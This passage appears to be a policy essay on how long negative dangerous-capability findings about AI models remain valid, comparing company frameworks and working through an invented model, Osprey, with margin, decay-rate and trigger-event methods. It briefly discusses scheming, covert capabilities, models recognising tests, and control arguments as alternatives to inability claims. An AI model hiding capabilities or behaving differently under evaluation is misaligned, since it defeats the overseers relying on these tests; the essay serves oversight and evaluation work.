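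Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed. It must also do so within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed. Neither condition is met if an outsider publishes a scaffold that makes an already released model dangerous in biology. Anthropic could respond sooner, but the policy doesn't require an analysis until the next regular report.

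One provision does require the company to consider, in each report, whether certain decisions it made between reports to use a model internally still appear reasonable in light of "noteworthy new information". There is no equivalent for decisions to release a model to the public.

Old findings can also go out of date because the threshold has changed. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger it had in mind. A finding that a model was below the previous threshold does not show whether it is below the new one, even if nobody has found a better way to use the model.

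The cyber template, DeepMind's case and Anthropic's policy compare as follows.

| | Allowance for better elicitation later | How long a finding stands | What forces a new look | Are released models included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber template, 2024 | A cautious threshold, by an unstated amount | No fixed period | New risks that monitoring uncovers after release | Yes, through monitoring |
| DeepMind's scheming case and the Gemini 2.5 Pro rule, 2025 | The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level | Until the next regular test, or four months for "immediate successors" | No defined events in the safety case | The safety case concerns internal use |
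| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, 2026 | None in the rules for Risk Reports | Until the next Risk Report, in three to six months | A significantly more capable model, or an internal one with significantly greater risks | Yes, all publicly deployed models |

The firmest provisions in all of these concern new models. A company can anticipate and schedule a new model, whereas anyone may produce a better scaffold for an old one at any time.

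### What the critics counted

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's 34 percent. Several of the criteria are relevant to old negative results.

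| What the framework should contain | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| A case that elicitation is thorough enough to match realistic attackers | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| A schedule for repeating tests | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| An account of how later enhancements affect the assessment | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Most companies give no such account |
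| Monitoring of outside changes, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | Ten companies at 10% or below |

The best companies describe their current elicitation methods better than they plan for improvements in elicitation. OpenAI scored 90 percent for describing several elicitation strategies, but no company scored more than 50 percent for explaining how later enhancements would affect its findings. A company that tracks only its models won't notice when cheaper elicitation falsifies a claim about attackers with a fixed budget.

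Naver, a South Korean technology company, commits to testing its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. But a performance trigger works only if someone measures performance with current methods. A company that keeps using its old scaffold could miss the sixfold increase that should prompt a test.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies describe their thresholds in vague terms, such as "meaningful uplift", without defining "meaningful". This makes it hard to discount an old result for its age, because nobody can say how far below the threshold the model was or whether a gain of 20 points would matter.

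These scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more or less often than it promises. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They scored an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which earned full marks for setting its test schedule by both time and computing power. The current policy sets an interval for reports, so those marks don't apply to it.

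The companies have a case for keeping their commitments vague. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give highly specific detail about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues grant that discretion may be pragmatic when the science is this uncertain, but they object that phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" leave outsiders unable to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. By contrast, Anthropic could report its three-day delay in 2024 as a lapse because its old policy had set a date.

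The wording of these frameworks matters more now that the law refers to them. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, under which they give the AI Office frameworks that meet specified criteria. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to re-test every released model twice a year would be easy to enforce, and some companies may avoid making one for that reason.

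### Ruling capabilities out in late 2026

Companies still make inability claims about their strongest models, especially in biology. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

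The definition compares the team with one that has access only to the best AI models of 2023, and this fixed baseline helps anyone reading an old result. If the comparison were with current AI tools, each new model would seem to add less as other tools improved, and the same performance could later fall below the threshold.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. This doubt matters most for rules like Google's, which extend a negative result to models that don't exist yet. It is less of a problem for the finding about Mythos 5.2 itself, where the open question is how much more capability could be revealed by better elicitation.

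Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the company's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". This inability claim is similar in kind to DeepMind's claim about stealth but more cautious, since the DeepMind case concluded that its model "could not" cause severe harm. A claim that something is unlikely can weaken gradually as evidence comes in. Anthropic lists as limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. The inability claim is only one of eight claims in that part of the report. Others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and how well the company's protections would work, so a better scaffold would weaken the overall argument but not necessarily defeat it.

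In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and security without waiting for a firm finding. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

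OpenAI describes the Critical level as what a model can do "with the right tools and access", which includes finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and developing exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Failing with poor tools therefore does not show that a model is below that level. This wording may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework.

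## How can a safety case discount an old negative result?

Company policies set dates for the next test or report, but they rarely explain why an old negative result should hold until then. A safety case could give a reason by estimating how far the model was from the threshold and how often better methods appear, and by listing the news that should end the claim early. The table gives a method for each, with examples that use made-up figures for an invented language model called Osprey.

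| Method | What it tells the developer | What others have published | What is original in the Osprey example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | How much more spending would reach the threshold | Proposals for margins of safety and safety buffers | Converting the margin into tokens and months |
| Surprise | How long confidence lasts while new methods keep appearing | A formula for the decay of confidence in evidence | Using a rate of discovery to set a review date |
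| Event | Which news should reopen the claim at once | Registers of evidence with triggers for re-testing | Applying the triggers to outsiders' elicitation methods |

### Replacing the word "cannot"

Suppose a safety case says that Osprey "cannot break into corporate networks". Nobody could tell from that sentence what would refute it or when to check it again. A usable version needs at least these entries:

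| Part of the claim | Entry for Osprey |
|---|---|
| Model | Osprey 1.0, with unchanged weights, running on the developer's computers |
| Task and threshold | 200 simulated networks; dangerous if the model breaks into 50% of them |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per network, which cost $50; no further training |
| Methods tried | The developer's own scaffold and the two best public ones |
| Result | 5% within 2 million tokens, 30% within 50 million |
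| Date | 1 June 2026 |
| Conclusion | 95% confidence that no public method reaches the threshold within the budget |

A negative result from a test run in June remains valid for what was tested, but by December the conclusion that the model lacks the capability has to cover scaffolds that did not exist in June. Confidence in that conclusion can therefore fall on a predictable schedule, even if the testers correctly estimated at the time how often their tests miss a capability.

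*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a similar record called the Evidence Validity Register. Each entry ties a piece of evidence to a configuration of the system, including the model, prompts, tools and permissions. It also lists a date, an owner, a review date, an optional expiry date and the changes that would invalidate the evidence. Permission to use the system can't outlast the evidence it depends on. If an entry doesn't list the components it depends on, any change above the smallest size calls for a re-test, which is a sensible rule for a safety case that doesn't specify its scaffold.

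The register has no separate line for the elicitation budget or the methods tried, so the Osprey table adds them. Srivastava describes the register as a proposal that nobody has yet validated in practice.

### The margin method

Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring dangerous capabilities on a continuous scale, so a developer can see how far a model is from the threshold. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protections start at a capability level below the one people currently consider hazardous. The calculation below goes further by estimating how long such a gap might last.

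Osprey's score rose by 25 points when its budget rose 25-fold, from 2 million to 50 million tokens. A 25-fold increase is about 1.4 tenfold increases, so the slope is about 18 points per tenfold increase. The threshold is another 20 points up. If the slope stays the same, reaching it takes

50 million × 10^(20/17.9) ≈ 660 million tokens

or about 13 times the tested budget. That sounds like a comfortable margin, but at $1 per million tokens it comes to only $660 per network. The claim is useful only if the attackers in question would not spend that much.

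The calculation assumes that an attacker makes one long attempt. Two attempts at $50 each could be much cheaper. If Osprey had an independent 30 percent chance of breaking into each network, two attempts would succeed 51 percent of the time, for $100. If it always broke into the same 60 networks and never into the other 140, a second attempt would add nothing. The developer has to test Osprey on some networks several times to learn which case is closer to the truth.

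Extending the slope beyond 50 million tokens also assumes that performance won't level off. The slope over the last doubling of the budget, which McFadyen and colleagues use, would be a better guide for Osprey than the slope over the whole range. If Osprey had scored 27 percent at 25 million tokens, its final slope would be 10 points per tenfold increase in budget, and it would reach the threshold at about 5 billion tokens. If it had scored 22 percent instead, it would reach the threshold at about 280 million.

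*Beyond Success Rate* recommends taking both scores from the same completed runs, which avoids mistaking luck in one set of runs for an effect of the budget. With only 200 networks, a score of 30 percent still has an error of about 6 points either way. The original calculation would put the threshold at 250 million tokens if Osprey's true score at 50 million tokens were 35 percent, and at 2.8 billion if it were 25 percent. A safety case should report that range and plan for the low end.

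The margin becomes a period of time if the attacker has a fixed amount of money and tokens get cheaper. If prices fall tenfold a year, $50 will buy 660 million tokens in about 13 months. Slower falls give the claim much longer:

| Fall in the price of Osprey's tokens | Time until $50 buys 660 million |
|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 13 months |
| Fivefold a year | 19 months |
| Fourfold a year | 22 months |
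| 30% a year | About 7 years |
| None | Never |

Published price trends seem to support the faster rates. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell about five- to tenfold a year. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price across models fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, a roughly fourfold drop each year.

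But these trends compare different models. Much of the fall comes from newer models that do the same work more cheaply, which doesn't make Osprey cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a company changing the token price of a given proprietary model. They also cite an estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30 percent a year. That rate is a better starting point for a model that people run themselves, although better software could cut their costs faster. Thirteen months is therefore probably too short for a fixed model, and falling prices alone might never end a claim about a hosted one.

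The margin method accounts only for larger token budgets with methods the testers already had. If a new scaffold added 15 points at every budget, Osprey would reach the threshold at about 95 million tokens instead of 660 million. If the scaffold added 20 points, Osprey would reach the threshold at the budget the developer had already tested.

### The surprise method

The surprise method treats discoveries of better methods as random events that happen at some average rate. Anthropic's earlier policy contained a rough version of this idea. It required a new assessment after six months' worth of elicitation improvements. The policy used calendar time because the company did "not yet have a metric" for the effect of these improvements, according to a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote.

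Suppose that methods good enough to overturn the claim about Osprey appear at a rate *r* of 0.3 a year, which means a 26 percent chance of at least one in any year. The developer starts with 95 percent confidence. After *t* years, its confidence that no such method has become public is

95% × *e*^(−*rt*)

where *e* is about 2.718. This falls to 82 percent after six months. If the safety case requires 90 percent confidence, the claim lasts about two months. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

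| Overturning methods per year | Confidence after six months | Time until confidence falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 6.5 months |
| 0.3 | 82% | 2 months |
| 1.0 | 58% | 20 days |

These periods are short partly because the developer started only 5 percentage points above the required confidence. If the developer had started at 99 percent, the claim would last nearly four months at a rate of 0.3. With the original starting confidence and a requirement of only 80 percent, it would last nearly seven months at the same rate.

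The rate also depends on the margin. Osprey's best score is 20 points below the threshold, so only discoveries that add at least 20 points on this kind of task matter. If its best score were 10 percent, a discovery would have to add 40 points, and the rate would presumably be lower. A developer can therefore make a claim last longer by testing at larger budgets with better scaffolds, if the score stays low.

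The formula assumes that the developer learns nothing after the test. A developer that follows the research can discount the result more slowly, because a period without bad news is evidence that the claim still holds. Suppose it would notice 80 percent of methods that overturn the result as soon as they appeared. If it has seen none, it could have missed only the other 20 percent, so the effective rate is 0.06 a year. The claim then lasts about 11 months instead of two.

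The developer gets this benefit only by monitoring. Under Srivastava's rules, a lack of reports about a source of harm that nobody monitors counts as unresolved, never as evidence of safety. Monitoring also can't catch methods that attackers keep secret, so the developer should be cautious about assuming that it would notice 80 percent.

### Why confidence doesn't really fall smoothly

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) applies almost the same formula to evidence about AI systems in general. It argues that organisations often lack enough evidence to make confident decisions about AI, and that the evidence they do have goes out of date as users, markets and rules change. It gives confidence at time *t* as roughly Conf₀ × *e*^(−λ(*t*−*t*₀)), where Conf₀ is the confidence at the time of the test, *t*₀, and λ is the rate of decay. It recommends basing the interval between reviews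 on a measured rate of decay rather than on habit.

In a footnote, they concede that the formula is "illustrative rather than derived", and that real decay is often uneven and "frequently discontinuous". The discontinuity matters greatly for inability claims. After six months at a rate of 0.3, the formula gives 82 percent for Osprey, but a developer that saw every new method would never hold that confidence. There is an 86 percent chance that no overturning method would have appeared, and its confidence would then still be 95 percent. Otherwise, it would know that the claim was false. Because the 82 percent is an average of these two outcomes, it is useful in June for choosing a review date but poorly describes what anyone should believe in December.

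The formula also treats all bad news alike. A new scaffold that gets Osprey past the threshold should reduce confidence that it lacks the capability to almost zero, but the discovery of a broken grader should only return that confidence to its level before the test, say 70 percent.

Srivastava and Sah write that as evidence ages, an organisation's confidence eventually returns to what it would have been without any evidence, but their exponential formula falls to zero. If the curve levelled off at 70 percent, confidence in Osprey's claim would take about nine months to fall to 90 percent, instead of two. That curve would suit a developer mainly worried about mistakes in its own test. The curve that falls to zero is better for modelling the effect of new elicitation methods, because each method that works demonstrates the capability.

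### The event method

Because important news arrives suddenly, a safety case should list the events that will reopen a claim before its review date. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors monitor AI systems continuously and that regulators revoke a certification as soon as evidence invalidates the original safety case.

Srivastava's register makes the response proportional to the change. A change can have no effect, call for a person to review the evidence, require a re-test or make the evidence invalid. The effect depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence relies on the component that changed. The register tracks components of the system, such as its prompts, tools and data. It doesn't list outside research among them, but a developer could use the same scale for news about elicitation:

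| News | Effect on the claim about Osprey |
|---|---|
| A newer model passes the threshold with a scaffold already tried on Osprey | None |
| The price of Osprey's tokens halves | Review: recalculate the margin |
| A new scaffold adds 10 points to a similar model | Re-test within a month |
| A new scaffold adds 20 points or more to a similar model | Stop relying on the claim until a re-test |
| Someone steals the weights | Invalid, because the budget excluded further training |
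| Someone gets Osprey past 50% within the budget, and a repeat confirms it | Invalid, because the claim is false |

The limit of 20 points is Osprey's whole margin, and 10 points is half of it. A gain on another model doesn't prove that Osprey would gain as much. For example, Naptime greatly raised some models' scores but barely changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Still, a gain that would use up the whole margin is reason enough to stop relying on the claim for the few days a first re-test might take.

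Such a list can miss small improvements that add up. Five scaffolds that each add 4 points could together use up Osprey's margin without triggering anything. Srivastava acknowledges that the register doesn't model the build-up of many small changes, and advises organisations to set a limit on the total. For Osprey, the developer could re-test once the gains reported since June add up to 10 points, even though the gains probably overlap.

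Someone also has to record why news did or didn't reopen the claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for this. A defeater is a fact or event that weakens a safety claim, such as unreliable evidence or a mistaken assumption. Each card lists what revealed the defeater, which version of the system it affects, the conditions under which it applies, what the developer did about it, the risk that remains and what should prompt another review. Gohar and colleagues based the form on 46 papers and tried it in two case studies, so there is little evidence yet on how well it works.

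They also point out that existing frameworks for continuous monitoring need people to specify the triggers in advance. People can't list a kind of discovery that nobody has imagined, so a claim still needs a review date. The register uses the date or the triggering event, whichever comes first.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

Osprey runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can re-test, restrict or withdraw it when the claim expires. Redwood Research recommends periodic re-testing, which could renew the claim for years without relying on any one result for more than a few months.

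If the developer publishes the weights, the claim has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy. If methods that overturn the claim appear at a rate of 0.3 a year, 95 percent confidence falls to 21 percent after five years. At 0.1 a year, it falls to 58 percent. Confidence stays above 90 percent for five years only if the rate is below about 0.01 a year.

The rate might well drop as researchers lose interest in an old model. If it began at 0.3 and halved every year, confidence would level off at about 62 percent. That is much higher than 21 percent, but still far too low for a decision the developer can't reverse.

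Publishing the weights also lets attackers train the model further and pay for computing instead of the developer's price per token. If hardware costs fell by 30 percent a year and nothing else changed, Osprey's margin against more spending would last about seven years. New scaffolds and training methods are therefore likely to invalidate the claim long before cheaper hardware does.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a new technique may reveal, after wide deployment, that a developer released a model without sufficient safeguards. The developer can urgently repair a hosted model, but may have no way to repair weights that people have already downloaded. An inability claim that justifies publishing weights therefore has to cover future methods from the start, which in practice requires a very large margin. A model that fails at basic steps even after training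 on them might have that margin, but Osprey does not, because it already breaks into 30 percent of the networks.

### What to do when the claim expires

At a rate of 0.3 a year and without monitoring, Osprey's claim expires in early August 2026. The June test then no longer gives enough confidence that Osprey isn't dangerous, though this doesn't mean that it has become dangerous. Srivastava and Sah list options for any decision whose evidence has become too weak, including gathering more evidence, postponing the decision and adding other protections. For an inability claim, the developer can re-test the model, narrow the claim or rest the safety case on safeguards.

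Repeating the June test would add little, so a re-test should concentrate on methods published since then. Suppose the best of them scores 42 percent at 50 million tokens. The claim still holds, but the margin has shrunk from 20 points to 8. If the slope is unchanged, Osprey would now reach the threshold at about 140 million tokens. Discoveries that add 8 points are presumably more common than those that add 20, so the next review should come sooner than the last one did.

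The developer could instead narrow the claim to a smaller budget or less skilled attackers. On the June curve, Osprey would score about 12 percent with 5 million tokens per network, so a claim limited to that budget would have a much larger margin. But the claim would apply to real attackers only if the developer could hold them to 5 million tokens, and people can open several accounts. Offering Osprey to fewer customers wouldn't be enough either, because under Srivastava's rules, a cap on the share of users limits the scale of the harm but doesn't count as blocking the route to it.

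If Osprey's margin keeps shrinking, the developer will eventually have to assume that the model can cause the harm and argue that safeguards will prevent it. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from inability arguments to control arguments like this one as AI systems grow more powerful. Control arguments require secure weights, so a developer that has published its model's weights can't make one. A control argument also needs its own budget, date and list of events.

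Preparing new safeguards takes time, so the developer should start before the inability claim expires. In the meantime, it could follow a rule from Srivastava's register. Evidence awaiting a re-test can support a system's current use until a stated deadline, but it can't support giving the system more authority. For example, Osprey could stay available to its existing users for a few weeks, but its developer couldn't connect it to new tools.

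### Are the rates just guesses?

Nobody has measured how often new methods overturn inability claims about fixed models, so the rate of 0.3 a year is a guess. Leaving a claim undated amounts to assuming a rate of zero, which is hard to defend given the retests since 2024. A developer can at least show how its conclusion changes over a plausible range of rates. If the safety case holds at 0.1 but not at 0.3, readers can see that the disagreement is about the rate.

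The rate can also be measured, as it has been for systematic reviews in medicine, which combine the results of many trials. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) applied survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, to 100 of these reviews. According to a summary of the study, the median review lasted 5.5 years before its conclusions changed, and significant new evidence appeared within two years for 23 percent. A constant rate of 0.13 a year fits both figures well, giving a median of 5.5 years and putting 22 percent of reviews out of date after two.

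Researchers could do the same for AI by choosing a list of inability claims in advance, re-testing the same models with the best new methods every few months, and publishing every result. If they followed claims for a total of 40 claim-years and overturned six, the estimated rate would be 0.15 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.33. With Osprey's starting confidence, the claim would last between two months and a year. The true uncertainty would be larger, because one new scaffold could overturn several claims at once.

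The starting confidence may be a bigger problem than the rate. Srivastava and Sah compare two organisations that both report 95 percent confidence, but one is right 95 percent of the time and the other only 65 percent. If Osprey's developer were like the second, its claim would have been below the required 90 percent on the day of the test, whatever rate it used. One way to check the starting confidence is to plant abilities in a model and measure how often testers miss them.

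### Does this require constant re-testing?

Computing costs are manageable in this example. Testing one method on all 200 networks costs at most $10,000, and a first check on 40 of them costs $2,000. If a new scaffold had raised Osprey's true success rate to 50 percent, the chance of 12 or fewer successes in 40 would be under 1 percent, so the smaller test would probably reveal a change that large. Testing directly at 660 million tokens per network would cost about $130,000, which is harder to justify every few months.

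Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models on benchmarks is rising 3- to 18-fold a year, and that testing some models on SWE-bench Verified now costs thousands of dollars. This mainly affects tests of new models. An old model's price per token usually stays the same, though testing it with newer methods may use more tokens.

Skilled people's time is probably the more serious constraint. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the European Union's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of a model, and longer evaluations could reach clearer conclusions. If a claim lasts two months, an evaluation of 20 business days takes up nearly half of it. Rather than testing all year round, the developer would do better to look for a larger margin, or to monitor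 new methods so that the claim lasts longer.

Srivastava writes that evidence has "a validity period, not a refresh rate", meaning that it needs attention when it expires or something relevant changes, rather than continuously. When an organisation can't afford all the checks it needs, Srivastava says it should check the highest-priority risks first, reserve some of the money for random audits and list what it left out. Without that list, readers can't tell an unchecked claim from one that passed. A developer with dozens of old models could use the same approach, starting with those that have the smallest margins and the most dangerous thresholds.

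### Does an old model still matter?

An attacker has little reason to use an old model if a stronger one is available on the same terms. Suppose another developer publishes the weights of a model that breaks into 80 percent of the networks at the same cost. A new scaffold that brings Osprey from 30 to 50 percent would then add very little to the danger. Osprey's developer could reasonably stop re-testing it for this risk, as long as the safety case gives that reason instead of still claiming that Osprey is too weak.

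But the terms are often different. The stronger model may have filters and monitoring that Osprey lacks, because Osprey's developer relied on the inability claim instead. An attacker might then prefer a weaker model that answers every request. Weaker models can also be better value for money. Gundlach and colleagues found that, as of November 2025, downloadable models offered the best value at low and middle prices, while proprietary models mostly led on accuracy.

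Even when a stronger model is public, Osprey's ability to break into networks still matters inside its developer's company if Osprey has access to source code and internal systems there. The developer should keep re-testing this ability until it removes that access or switches Osprey off.
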